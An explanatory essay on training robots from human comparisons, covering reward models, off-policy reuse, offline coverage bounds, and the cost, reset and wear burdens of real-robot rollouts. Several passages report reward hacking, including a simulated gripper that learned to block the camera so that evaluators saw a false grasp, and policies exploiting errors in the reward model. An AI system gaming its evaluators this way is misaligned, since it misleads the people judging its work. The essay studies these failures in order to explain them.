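# The cost and danger of robot rollouts when training from human comparisons

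## How robots are trained from comparisons and from demonstrations

People can teach a robot a task without writing down what counts as doing it well. In one method, people watch pairs of the robot's behaviours and say which is better, and a program trains the robot to behave in the ways they prefer. In another, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot, and the program trains the robot to repeat the person's actions. The methods differ in who moves the robot while it is still learning, which matters a lot with a real robot because it can wear out, break things or hurt someone.

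A robot arm that has to place a cup on a shelf receives camera images and joint angles many times a second and sends commands to its motors. The policy is the learned rule that turns these observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers. A rollout is one run of the policy, from the arm's starting position until it has placed the cup, dropped it or run out of time, recorded as a sequence of observations and actions.

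In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write the probability of a rollout as a product: the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that the policy picks a certain action and the probability that the world then moves to a certain next state. Calculating the policy's part takes little computation. The world's part (how a wet cup slides in a rubber grip, for example) comes from running the arm or from a simulator that approximates what the arm would do.

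Reinforcement learning is the standard way to improve a policy by trial and error. Each step of a rollout receives a number, the reward, and the algorithm changes the policy to raise the total. Somebody has to define the reward, which is hard for household tasks. The distance between a cup and a shelf is easy to compute, but an arm that minimises it may slam the cup down. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of setting a table, where a good reward would have to cover where the cutlery goes, how gently the robot handles the plates, how fast it works, and whether it points a knife at anyone.

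### The comparison loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written reward with one learned from human comparisons. Researchers had already trained policies from human ratings and rankings on smaller problems, and this paper, from OpenAI and DeepMind, extended the approach to deep neural networks. The method uses two networks, a policy and a reward model that scores each pair of observation and action. Three processes run at the same time, each using another's output.

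In the first process, the policy moves the arm through repeated attempts to place the cup. The reward model scores every step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high total scores more likely. At first the policy is random, so the arm flails. Christiano and colleagues drew a quarter of their comparisons on robot tasks from this untrained stage.

In the second process, software cuts clips one to two seconds long from the rollouts and shows a person two at a time. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", which removes the pair from the data. The contractors who did this work had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per pair on average. The two clips generally start from different situations, because the method does not assume that anyone can return the system to an arbitrary earlier state.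 One might show the arm lifting the cup off the table and the other might show it reaching the shelf, but the person still has to judge which shows better behaviour.

The program trains three reward models instead of one, draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and shows people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. This is meant to collect the most informative comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues found that it made results worse on some tasks.

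People can judge only what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

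The third process fits the reward model to the answers. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the arm carries the cup upright in clip A, and the reward model's total is −2. In clip B the cup tips, and the total is −3. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135 and exp(−3) about 0.050, the formula gives 0.135 / 0.185, or a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 101 and 100 would also give 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Chess Elo ratings similarly use the difference between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

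Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the answers people gave. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the upright cup, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, the tipping cup, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises B's total relative to A's. If the person calls a tie, training moves the two totals closer together.

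To correct for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however wide the gap. Without the correction, one accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair would carry a very large penalty and could distort the scores.

People judge whole clips, but the fitted model scores single steps, including steps in rollouts that nobody has watched. A few hundred comparisons can therefore guide a long training run. People have to keep comparing clips as training continues, though, because performance was poor when Christiano and colleagues took all their comparisons from the beginning of training.

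### How much new behaviour the learner needs

Levine and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning algorithms by which rollouts they can use. On-policy learning uses rollouts from the current policy, so the robot has to produce new ones whenever the policy changes. Off-policy learning trains on a store of rollouts from earlier policies, and the latest policy keeps adding to it. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset collected by a person, another robot or an older policy, and the new policy does not act until training is over.

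Christiano and colleagues used two on-policy algorithms, trust region policy optimisation for the simulated robots and advantage actor-critic for the games. The reward model keeps changing as new answers arrive, and they wanted algorithms that can cope with those changes. But on-policy learning also needs many fresh rollouts. Surveying the field in *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend it where simulation makes interaction easy to get, and consider off-policy learning often preferable where a real robot must interact with the world. Off-policy learning can reuse stored data, but it may misjudge the value of actions that the data hardly contains.

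Torne and colleagues made this switch for comparison training on a physical arm. They consider on-policy methods workable in simulation and for language models, where rollouts are easy to collect, but too wasteful of data on real robots. They start with recorded demonstrations of mixed quality. People compare pairs of recordings, and the researchers train a reward model on the answers and a policy on the whole dataset. They then run the new policy on the arm and add its rollouts to the dataset for the next round. In one task, the arm sets a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup. Comparison training can therefore work on hardware, at least at this scale, though the researchers changed the 2017 method considerably.

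### Copying a person's actions

The main alternative to training from comparisons is training from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy and a measure of the mismatch between its actions and the demonstrator's, and minimises that mismatch. In the cup example, a person steers the arm through the placement dozens of times. Each recorded moment pairs an observation with the command the person gave, and training makes that command more probable given that observation.

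The arm moved while the person was steering it, but it can stay switched off during training, while a computer fits the policy. Nobody has to design a reward either. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, lists this and the lower risk from exploration among the advantages of behaviour cloning. It traces the method back to work by Pomerleau in 1988. Developers now use the method at much larger scale, to train single policies that handle many tasks and even several kinds of robot.

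Training from demonstrations is limited because they cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered, and a policy's own small errors can carry it into others. It also requires someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues had this requirement in mind when they turned to comparisons. People can easily place a cup by remote control, but perhaps nobody can steer a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. They trained a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. Few people could have demonstrated a backflip with the robot's controls, but judging which of two attempts looks more like one doesn't require that skill.

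### What the 2017 experiments assumed about cost

Learning a reward model from comparisons reduces the human time needed for training. A person who scored every step directly would have to watch all of the training, which Christiano and colleagues thought unworkable for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people judged less than 1% of the behaviour. In the abstract of the conference version, they put the share at about 0.1%. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced results close to those of reinforcement learning with the true reward.

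Christiano and colleagues relied heavily on rollouts because "agent-environment interactions are often radically cheaper than human interaction." Training a policy for an Atari game for some 50 million steps took about a day on a rented machine and cost roughly $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already so close, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further. There was also little reason to limit rollouts. The backflip needed about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while OpenAI reports that the policy went through about 70 hours of experience, simulated much faster than real time.

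All of these experiments ran in software. The robots were simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, and the remaining tasks were Atari games. The results are good evidence that few comparisons can suffice, but they don't show what the rollouts would cost outside software.

In the standard versions of the simulated robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues removed this rule because an early ending would have given the policy a hint about the task that did not come from people. Instead, the run continued after a fall, with a penalty that the policy had to learn to avoid. This is sensible in a simulator, but a real kitchen arm that learned to handle cups this way would have to drop them repeatedly.

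On hardware, the cost relation tends to reverse. Gao and colleagues observe that real attempts use up time, equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise or to reset the scene afterwards. They add that a failure can break an object or leave the robot stuck. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) note that a single wrong action can damage the robot. Levine and colleagues call this kind of data collection expensive in robotics and dangerous in autonomous driving.

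The saving in human time is also less certain on a real robot. In a simulator, the policy can practise all night with nobody present. If somebody has to stand by the arm and put the cup back after each attempt, every rollout takes human time, even if nobody compares a clip from it. A comparison takes a few seconds, while an attempt with a real cup might take half a minute, plus the time to fetch the cup.

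Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, their blog post on the method, that the number of clip pairs, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method could suit real-world problems. That is a fair concern about the evaluator's workload, but for a physical robot the behaviour that nobody looks at may well be the larger problem, because the robot has to perform all of it. Christiano and colleagues did qualify their premise with "often", and it still holds for simulators. For an arm in a kitchen or a car on a road, it matters who must act to produce the behaviour that training needs, how often, and at what risk.

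## Why comparison training needs new behaviour from the learner

Comparison training uses rollouts for two purposes. They provide clips for people to judge, and they provide the attempts from which the reinforcement learning algorithm learns which actions lead to high scores. The 2017 method uses the same rollouts for both purposes, but training with fewer comparisons does not necessarily mean less work for the robot, because the policy still needs practice.

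### Clips to judge and attempts to learn from

For the simulated backflip, Christiano and colleagues watched about 45 minutes of behaviour (900 pairs of 1.5-second clips), while the policy practised for 70 hours. Halving the number of comparisons would have saved perhaps half an hour of human time, but the policy would still have had to practise, because only running the robot or a simulator shows what an action leads to.

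As a baseline, Christiano and colleagues also trained policies on each task's true reward, without human comparisons, and those policies still needed rollouts. A perfect reward model would therefore spare people from comparing clips, but the robot would still need hours of practice.

A good reward model can make the learner's practice more productive, but it can't replace it. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons produced slightly better results on the simulated robot tasks than the true reward did. They suggest that the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually comes before success.

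### How the policy outgrows its comparisons

A policy determines which situations the robot gets into. The policy's occupancy distribution describes how often the robot is in each situation and takes each action there. This distribution shifts during training.

At first the cup-placing arm only flails, so people comparing clips can do little more than prefer the one in which the gripper ends up nearer the cup. The reward model learns to score nearness, and after some training the arm reaches the cup reliably. It then mostly grips, lifts and tilts, which it hardly did in the clips people compared. The reward model still scores these steps, because a neural network returns a number for any input, but no human comparison has constrained those scores.

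Some of these scores will be too high and others too low. Training makes the policy repeat whatever scores well, so it drifts towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. If the model overrates a tight grip, the arm will learn to crush paper cups. People comparing fresh clips can see this and prefer a looser grip. The score for crushing then falls and the policy changes. When the arm gets as far as the shelf, it again meets new situations.

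### Two reward functions that the clips cannot tell apart

More comparisons of the same behaviour don't solve this problem. Suppose the reward model could learn either of two functions. The plain function gives one point for every second the cup stands on the shelf during a ten-second rollout. The careful function does the same, but subtracts eight points if the cup hits the shelf hard.

Suppose also that every clip people have compared shows gentle handling. In one two-second clip, the arm sets the cup down halfway through, which earns one point. In another, it is still carrying the cup, which earns nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both functions give the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. They also agree on every other pair of gentle clips, so they fit the comparisons equally well, no matter how many comparisons people have made. Training may produce either function, or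 a mixture, depending on chance factors such as the network's initial weights.

The functions disagree about rollouts that nobody has compared:

| Rollout | Plain function | Careful function |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle placement, cup on the shelf after 6 seconds | 4 | 4 |
| Slammed down, cup on the shelf after 3 seconds | 7 | 7 − 8 = −1 |

A policy trained on the plain function will learn to slam the cup, even though that function fits every human answer as well as the careful one does.

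One comparison that includes a hard contact would tell the two functions apart. Suppose the cup lands halfway through each of two clips, gently in one and hard in the other. The plain function scores them equally and predicts an even choice. The careful function scores them 1 and −7 and puts the chance that a person prefers the gentle clip above 99.9%. If the person does prefer it, the penalty is 0.69 for the plain function and almost zero for the careful one. But producing the hard clip requires slamming a cup onto a shelf, so on a real arm the most informative behaviour may also be the most harmful.

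### Training on early comparisons only

Christiano and colleagues tested their method by changing one component at a time, and the variant that used only early comparisons did poorly. On the simulated robot tasks, they averaged five runs per variant. Each run used 700 comparisons, answered by a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so neither fewer answers nor human error can explain why this variant did worse than the full method.

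Christiano and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in how often the policy visited different states. They explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximised this part could behave bizarrely.

Their example comes from a separate set of Atari tests, with three runs per variant and 5,000 to 5,500 simulated answers. In Pong, a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. When all the comparisons came from early in training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. An untrained policy misses often and rarely scores, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few won ones.

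Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) report a similar pattern in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They found that reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores from the reward model through behaviour that people did not want, persisted only when they froze the human feedback.

These results make a good case for continued feedback, but they all come from software. The 2017 test also compared only two schedules, one that spread the comparisons over training and one that took them all from early behaviour, when the policy could do very little. A fixed set of comparisons that included skilled attempts might have worked much better. The test also doesn't show how recent the compared behaviour has to be.

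In the standard 2017 method, the first 175 of the 700 comparisons on a robot task came from the untrained policy, and the other 525 followed at a falling rate, proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames of training so far. After two million frames, people answer at half the initial rate, after six million at a quarter, and after 18 million at a tenth. The schedule is a compromise: the reward model has to be usable from the start, but it must also keep up as the policy reaches new situations.

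For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on 500 comparisons of the untrained policy's behaviour before training the policy, to reduce the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn something bad from the reward model. They also used only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would have enough influence.

### Reusing old experience

People must keep judging new behaviour, but the policy can also learn from old behaviour. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) replaced the on-policy algorithms used in 2017 with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, so that the policy could keep learning from stored rollouts.

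A changing reward model makes stored steps harder to reuse. Each step contains an observation, an action, the observation that followed and a score. When new comparisons change the reward model, the stored scores become out of date, and a policy trained on them would be pursuing several old goals at once. PEBBLE therefore recomputes every stored score whenever the reward model changes. The observations and actions stay valid, because new human answers don't change what happened when the arm moved. This relabelling takes some computation but no robot time.

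PEBBLE also starts with a period of practice without human judgment. For 10,000 time steps, the policy gets a reward for reaching situations unlike those already in the store. The first clips people see then show more varied behaviour than random movement would, which gives them something to judge. This reduces the number of comparisons but requires the learner to move more before anyone watches, which is easier to accept in a simulator than on hardware.

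On three simulated walking and running tasks, with ten runs each, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward with 1,400 comparisons. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 comparisons, it did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A program answered the comparisons in these tests. In a smaller demonstration, the researchers answered 50 comparisons themselves to teach the simulated hopping robot a backflip. The 2017 work used about 900, but nobody compared the two methods directly on that task.

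Robot arm tasks required more feedback. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 simulated answers on four of them, such as opening a window, and up to 50,000 on two harder ones. At four seconds per comparison, a person would need about 55 hours to give 50,000 answers.

Later work has reduced these numbers. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe in *STAR* that with so few answers, the reward model overfits and the policy then exploits its mistakes. They limit how far apart the model can push the scores of two clips, and they keep the policy close to actions that the stored experience supports. On six simulated tasks, they used 100 to 4,000 comparisons, depending on difficulty, and reached on average 94% of the performance of soft actor-critic with the true reward. PEBBLE reached 53% with the same numbers of comparisons.

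In these online tests, the policy still acted in the simulator as it learned. PEBBLE also alternates between feedback and practice. On the walking and running tasks, the policy went through about 20 episodes between rounds of comparisons.

Relabelling can't remove the need for new behaviour, because it changes the scores of old events without adding new ones. Suppose people start to prefer cups placed with the handle facing outward. Relabelling helps if the arm has sometimes turned the handle outward by accident, because it raises the scores of those rollouts and the policy can learn from them at once. But if the arm has never turned a cup, the stored data doesn't show which motor commands turn one or how the cup slips in the grip. The policy may estimate that an untried action would work, but such estimates are often too optimistic, so the arm has to try the action to find out.

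### How recent the behaviour has to be

Off-policy methods show that comparison training doesn't have to be strictly on-policy. The policy can learn from old experience, and people can judge clips from slightly older versions of it. The remaining question is how old the clips can be.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined which clips existing methods show to people. In a small test, a simulated agent had to cross a square to a goal as fast as possible. Clips chosen at random from the whole store, or because several reward models disagreed most about them, mostly showed behaviour that the current policy no longer produced. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the policy with what it was learning at the time. This may explain why selection by disagreement, which Christiano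 and colleagues used, made results worse on some of their tasks.

Hu and colleagues' simple remedy was to pick clips at random from only the ten most recent rollouts and to draw half of the policy's training experience from the same rollouts. On six simulated movement tasks and three arm tasks, with five runs each, this generally beat PEBBLE given the same number of simulated answers. When they took 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole store instead, performance on the movement tasks declined.

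They considered a stricter version, in which the current policy produces new rollouts solely for people to compare. Every clip would then match the current policy exactly, but the extra rollouts would use up interaction that the off-policy algorithm was supposed to save. Recent clips from the store were close enough. Methods like these therefore don't strictly need on-policy clips. People need to judge behaviour that is recent and relevant to what the policy is doing now, which ordinary practice already produces.

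### What a fixed set of recordings must contain

A policy that keeps practising can supply clips of new skills as it learns them, whereas offline methods depend on what their recordings already contain. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically when such recordings are enough.

They assume that people compare whole rollouts and, at first, that the effects of actions are known. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across those functions, measured relative to a set of reference rollouts such as the recordings themselves.

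In the cup example, both the plain and the careful function remain possible because they fit the answers equally well. Slamming is worth 7 points under one and −1 under the other, while gentle placement is worth 4 under both, so the algorithm chooses gentle placement. Gentle recordings are enough here because they already show the behaviour that people want. A method that trains on one reward estimate lacks this protection, since its estimate might give slamming 7 points.

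The guarantee depends on coverage, which Zhan and colleagues measure with a coefficient C. Let r\* be the true reward function and r any candidate the reward model could represent. For two rollouts A and B, the candidate's error is

e(A, B) = [r\*(A) − r\*(B)] − [r(A) − r(B)]

This is how badly r misjudges the difference between A and B. The coefficient is then

C = max over r of { average of e(A, B), with A from the target policy and B from the reference rollouts } / √{ average of e(A, B)², with A and B from the compared recordings }

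with zero as its minimum. The target policy is the one that the learner should match, ideally the best possible. The denominator measures a candidate's typical error on pairs like those people compared, which more answers can reduce. The numerator measures its error on the desired behaviour. C therefore gives the most by which an error on the recordings can grow when the reward model scores the target policy.

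If J stands for a policy's average true reward, the main result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target) − J(learned) ≤ C κ √[ c log(M/δ) / N ]

N is the number of comparisons, M reflects how many different reward functions the model can represent, and c is a constant. κ is large when people's choices can become so predictable that they reveal little about how much two rollouts differ. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of C.

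Now suppose the cup is steel and the shelf is padded, so people prefer the quick, hard placement. The plain function is then correct, and the target policy slams the cup. On a hard rollout paired with a gentle one, the careful function's error is (7 − 4) − (−1 − 4) = 8. If all the recordings are gentle, its error on them is zero, so C is 8 divided by zero, or infinite, and the guarantee no longer holds. The cautious algorithm will keep placing the cup gently however many comparisons people make.

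If one recorded pair in a hundred compares a hard placement with a gentle one, the denominator becomes √(0.01 × 64) = 0.8, and C is 10. Reaching the same accuracy then takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as when C is 1. Rare examples of the desired behaviour help, but people have to make many comparisons to benefit from them.

Offline learning with ordinary rewards has a similar limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that when the recordings miss part of what the best policy does, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that made them. With a reward for every step, it is enough for the recordings to contain each step of the desired behaviour somewhere.

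Zhan and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage is not sufficient for learning from comparisons of whole rollouts, even if the true reward is just a sum over steps. One recording may show a good grip and another a good landing, but people have not judged a rollout with both. If any given step is at most twice as likely under the target policy as in the recordings, a particular sequence of 20 steps may still be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

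When the effects of actions are unknown, as on most real robots, the bound gains a second term with its own coverage coefficient, which measures how well the recordings show what happens when the robot acts as the target policy would. This coefficient doesn't depend on human answers. The bound therefore has a separate term for each of the two reasons rollouts are needed, and a dataset can meet one need without meeting the other. For example, people might have judged enough hard placements to show that they like them, while the recordings still contain too few to predict whether the cup will bounce.

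These are worst-case results. An infinite coefficient removes the guarantee, but a policy may still do well if the reward model happens to extrapolate correctly. The coefficient can also be much smaller when the possible reward functions are simple. For instance, if the score is known to change linearly with speed, slow placements at several speeds help predict the scores of fast ones. But linearity is often a poor assumption for contact with objects and people, since pushing slightly harder can break a cup. If no recording resembles the desired behaviour and nothing justifies extrapolating to it, somebody has to demonstrate it, a simulator has to produce it, or the robot has to try it.

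## What a rollout costs on a real machine

When a simulated arm drops a cup, the program puts the cup back instantly and carries on. When a real arm drops one, somebody has to pick it up, and perhaps repair the gripper, while the arm stands idle. A rough formula for the cost of training a robot from comparisons is

cost = n (t + s)(m + w/k) + n d + q a w

Here n is the number of rollouts, t is the time one rollout takes, and s is the time to reset afterwards. An hour with the robot costs m, which covers floor space, electricity and a share of the purchase price. A supervisor earns w an hour and looks after k robots at once, so supervision costs w/k an hour for each robot. The expected repair cost per rollout, d, is the chance that something breaks multiplied by the average repair bill. People also answer q comparisons, each taking time a, and for simplicity they earn the same wage as the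 supervisor.

Reset time counts at the full hourly rate because the robot can't practise until its cup is back in place. Christiano and colleagues used a simulator, where the terms for resets, supervision and repairs drop out, so they had little to pay for except computers and human answers.

### From comparisons to robot hours

For the simulated robots, 700 comparisons of two 1.5-second clips show 35 minutes of behaviour. Judging them takes 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds per answer. If the clips were less than 1% of everything the policy did, a real robot would have had to move for more than 58 hours.

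This is an estimate calculated from rounded figures, and it assumes that the 1% applies to each robot task. With the 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version, the same calculation gives 583 hours.

The lower figure fits the backflip, the only robot run whose length OpenAI reported in hours. People saw about 1.1% of its 70 hours. The lower figure also fits the step counts. A 1.5-second clip contains 15 to 60 time steps, depending on the robot, so 58 hours contain 2 to 8 million steps. Christiano and colleagues halved the rate of questions after 2 million steps, which suggests runs of roughly that length.

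The robot therefore moves for about five minutes per comparison, while the person needs about four seconds to answer.

Real robots can learn simple tasks faster than this. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review several years of robot projects, many of them at Google. In their experience, a robot arm using an off-policy algorithm needs two to four hours of practice to learn to open a door or stack Lego blocks. A four-legged robot learned to walk from two hours of data. Standard on-policy algorithms, the kind used in 2017, can need around ten times as many samples as off-policy ones, though careful tuning can reduce this to two or three times on some tasks.

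At the other extreme, seven arms made more than 500,000 attempts over a few months to train a policy that could grasp unfamiliar objects from camera images. None of these robots learned from comparisons, so the figures indicate only how much practice a policy may need once it has a usable reward. A reward model that changes during training could increase the amount of practice needed.

### A worked example

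Suppose the cup-placing arm needs 58.3 hours of movement and each attempt lasts 30 seconds. That makes 7,000 attempts. Suppose also that each reset takes 30 seconds, the robot costs $10 an hour, people earn $20 an hour, and the arm needs a $200 repair every 1,000 attempts. These times and prices are invented, but they show how the terms compare:

| Cost | One person per robot | One person for seven robots that reset themselves |
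|---|---|---|
| Machine time | $1,167 | $1,167 |
| Supervision | $2,333 | $333 |
| Repairs | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Judging 700 comparisons | $16 | $16 |
| Total | $4,916 | $2,916 |

In the first column, the arm and its supervisor are busy for 117 hours, nearly three working weeks. Judging the comparisons takes less than an hour. An off-policy algorithm that needed a tenth of the attempts would save about $4,400, while halving the number of comparisons would save $8.

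Much research on learning from comparisons aims to reduce the number of answers people must give. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) first train a reward model on data from earlier tasks, then adapt it to a new task with a few new comparisons. They report needing 20 times less feedback in simulation, on the Meta-World arm tasks, and they also tried the method on a real Franka arm.

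In the cup example, a 20-fold cut would save $15. The saving is larger on tasks that require many answers. PEBBLE's hardest arm tasks used up to 50,000 answers, which would cost about $1,100 at four seconds each. A 20-fold cut would reduce that to $56.

### Putting everything back

Ibarz and colleagues describe two projects in which people did the resets by hand. In one, an arm learned to shoot a hockey puck, and a person brought the puck back each time. In the other, a legged robot learned to walk, and a person returned it to the start whenever it reached the end of a five-metre workspace. Both projects stopped collecting data when the people doing the resets began to have back pain. By then, the projects had a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials, compared with 7,000 in the cup example.

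In some tasks, the robot can do its own resets. A grasping robot can work over a bin with raised sides, so it only has to open its gripper to drop the object back in. Projects with this arrangement collected millions of trials. Another robot, which learned to put a block into a shape-sorting cube, held the cube in its other hand and moved it to a new position between attempts.

For many household tasks, resetting the scene between attempts may be as hard as the task itself. To practise screwing on a bottle cap, the robot must also be able to unscrew it. If it practises cutting vegetables, someone has to keep supplying vegetables.

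Manual resets are a particular problem for comparison training, because people tend to use comparisons when success is hard to define in code. The grasping robots could check their own success from the gripper's position and camera images, so nobody had to compare clips. A robot that sets a table repeatedly would have to clear it and put every item back in a suitable place. A script for that reset may be no easier to write than a reward for setting the table. The tasks that most need human judgment may therefore also need the most resetting by hand.

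In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained the D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, using a reward for movements that were varied but predictable. The training used no human feedback, but the robot had to practise from scratch on hardware, as a robot trained from comparisons might.

Sharma and colleagues tried two ways of getting the robot back on its feet. A scripted movement was slow and didn't work from every position. They also used a program that waited for a person to set the robot upright and then started the next run. This was faster, but somebody had to be there, and the program sometimes started too early, so the researchers had to filter out the faulty runs.

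Resets became harder as the robot improved. Once it could walk, it kept reaching the edges of its four-by-four-metre pen, where the tracking cameras were less accurate. The researchers enlarged the area, recalibrated the cameras and shortened the runs from 200 steps to 100, then 80, then 60. The shortest runs began to hurt learning.

Training took 20 hours spread over three days, including maintenance, and produced about 300,000 steps. If the robot took ten steps a second, as it did in later tests, it moved for 8.3 of those hours. At the same ratio, 58 hours of movement would take 140 hours of training, or three weeks at 20 hours every three days.

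### How many robots one person can watch

Ibarz and colleagues report that in most robot learning experiments up to 2020, one operator closely watched one robot. The operator reset the scene, stopped the robot before it did something unsafe and restarted it after failures. The arms that learned to grasp unfamiliar objects were an exception, because one person looked after seven of them around the clock. This worked because the arms reset themselves and could move only within a restricted space above their bins.

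Hiring fewer people doesn't achieve the same thing. If a person does every reset, the number of robots is limited to

k ≤ (t + s) / s

If each attempt takes 30 seconds and each reset takes another 30, one person can keep at most two robots running, with no time left to watch either. To keep seven running, that person would have to finish each reset in five seconds.

Robots can also get in each other's way. Sharma and colleagues began with two D'Kitty robots in one pen, but collisions became more likely as the robots learned to move around, so the researchers continued with only one about two-fifths of the way through training.

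Leaving robots unattended also causes problems. During round-the-clock data collection, Ibarz and colleagues noticed that the ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night, which left the images very dark. In comparison training, people might answer "can't tell" to such clips the next morning, and the robot time spent recording them would be wasted.

The evaluators also have to keep up with the robot. Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered at uneven rates, and progress on the simulated hopping robot was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. A delay matters little in a simulator because the program can pause. If the answers for a real arm come late, the arm either waits at full hourly cost or keeps practising for an outdated reward.

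### Wear during training and afterwards

Early in training, a policy tries commands with a lot of random variation. Ibarz and colleagues explain that the resulting jerky movements strain motors and gearboxes, and that repeated falls quickly damage walking robots. The D'Kitty needed about an hour to learn to stay upright and five or six hours to develop a regular gait. During training, Sharma and colleagues had to tighten its screws and sometimes replace motors.

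They found that limiting motor power to about half of the maximum avoided the motor replacements. That is an easy fix for a small walking robot, but weaker motors could also prevent a robot from learning a task that requires speed or force. Smoother commands can also protect the hardware, although Ibarz and colleagues note that they can take extra tuning.

The repair cost per rollout, d, is probably highest at the start, when the robot has learned least. The 2017 method draws a quarter of its comparisons from this stage. PEBBLE's opening period of varied movement produces better clips, but on hardware it might also loosen more screws.

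Wear can change a robot's behaviour long before anything breaks. Ibarz and colleagues found that one of their best grasping policies was sensitive to the condition of the gripper's fingers, and its performance on a single robot fell by 5% in as few as 800 grasps. For comparison, the seven arms that made 500,000 attempts between them averaged about 71,000 each.

The way a robot responds to commands can change even more in walking robots. In extreme cases, this change made a policy stop working after only a few weeks. Hardware faults and changes in battery level can have similar effects. A policy may therefore need more practice after training ends, and more comparisons if the robot enters situations that people haven't judged.

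### When wear decides a comparison

Wear also makes comparisons harder to interpret, because a person may prefer a clip for reasons unrelated to the policy. Suppose the same policy succeeds at placing a cup in 90% of attempts with new rubber fingers and in 85% with worn ones. People compare one attempt with each set of fingers, preferring a success to a failure and otherwise calling a tie.

The attempt with new fingers wins when it succeeds and the other fails, which happens in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of pairs. The attempt with worn fingers wins in 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%. Excluding ties, the attempt with new fingers wins 61% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score difference of about 0.46, although the policy was the same both times.

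People are right to prefer the cup that stays in the grip. But if the reward model receives the commands and no information about the fingers, it may learn from their answers to give a low score to a grip that used to work. If an engineer uses the answers to compare two versions of the policy, the later version may seem worse only because the robot was more worn when it ran. This bias is systematic during training, since later versions always run on a more worn robot.

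Stored experience becomes less reliable too. PEBBLE can recompute the scores of old steps when people change their minds about what is good. But if the robot's fingers have worn, the old steps no longer show what the same commands would do now. New scores can't correct that, so the robot has to collect new steps.

Hu and colleagues show people only the ten most recent rollouts, which should reduce the effect of wear on comparisons, although they introduced this for another reason and tested it in simulation. If performance falls steadily by 5% over 800 grasps, it changes by less than 0.1% over ten. For comparing finished policies, Ibarz and colleagues recommend A/B testing, in which both policies run under the same conditions. Alternating the policies on the same arm exposes both to nearly the same wear.

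### What comparisons on real arms require

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of paired test to rank seven publicly available policies. Evaluators at seven universities and research institutions made 612 comparisons on Franka arms. The comparisons weren't used for training, but they give an idea of how much work it takes for people to compare behaviour on hardware.

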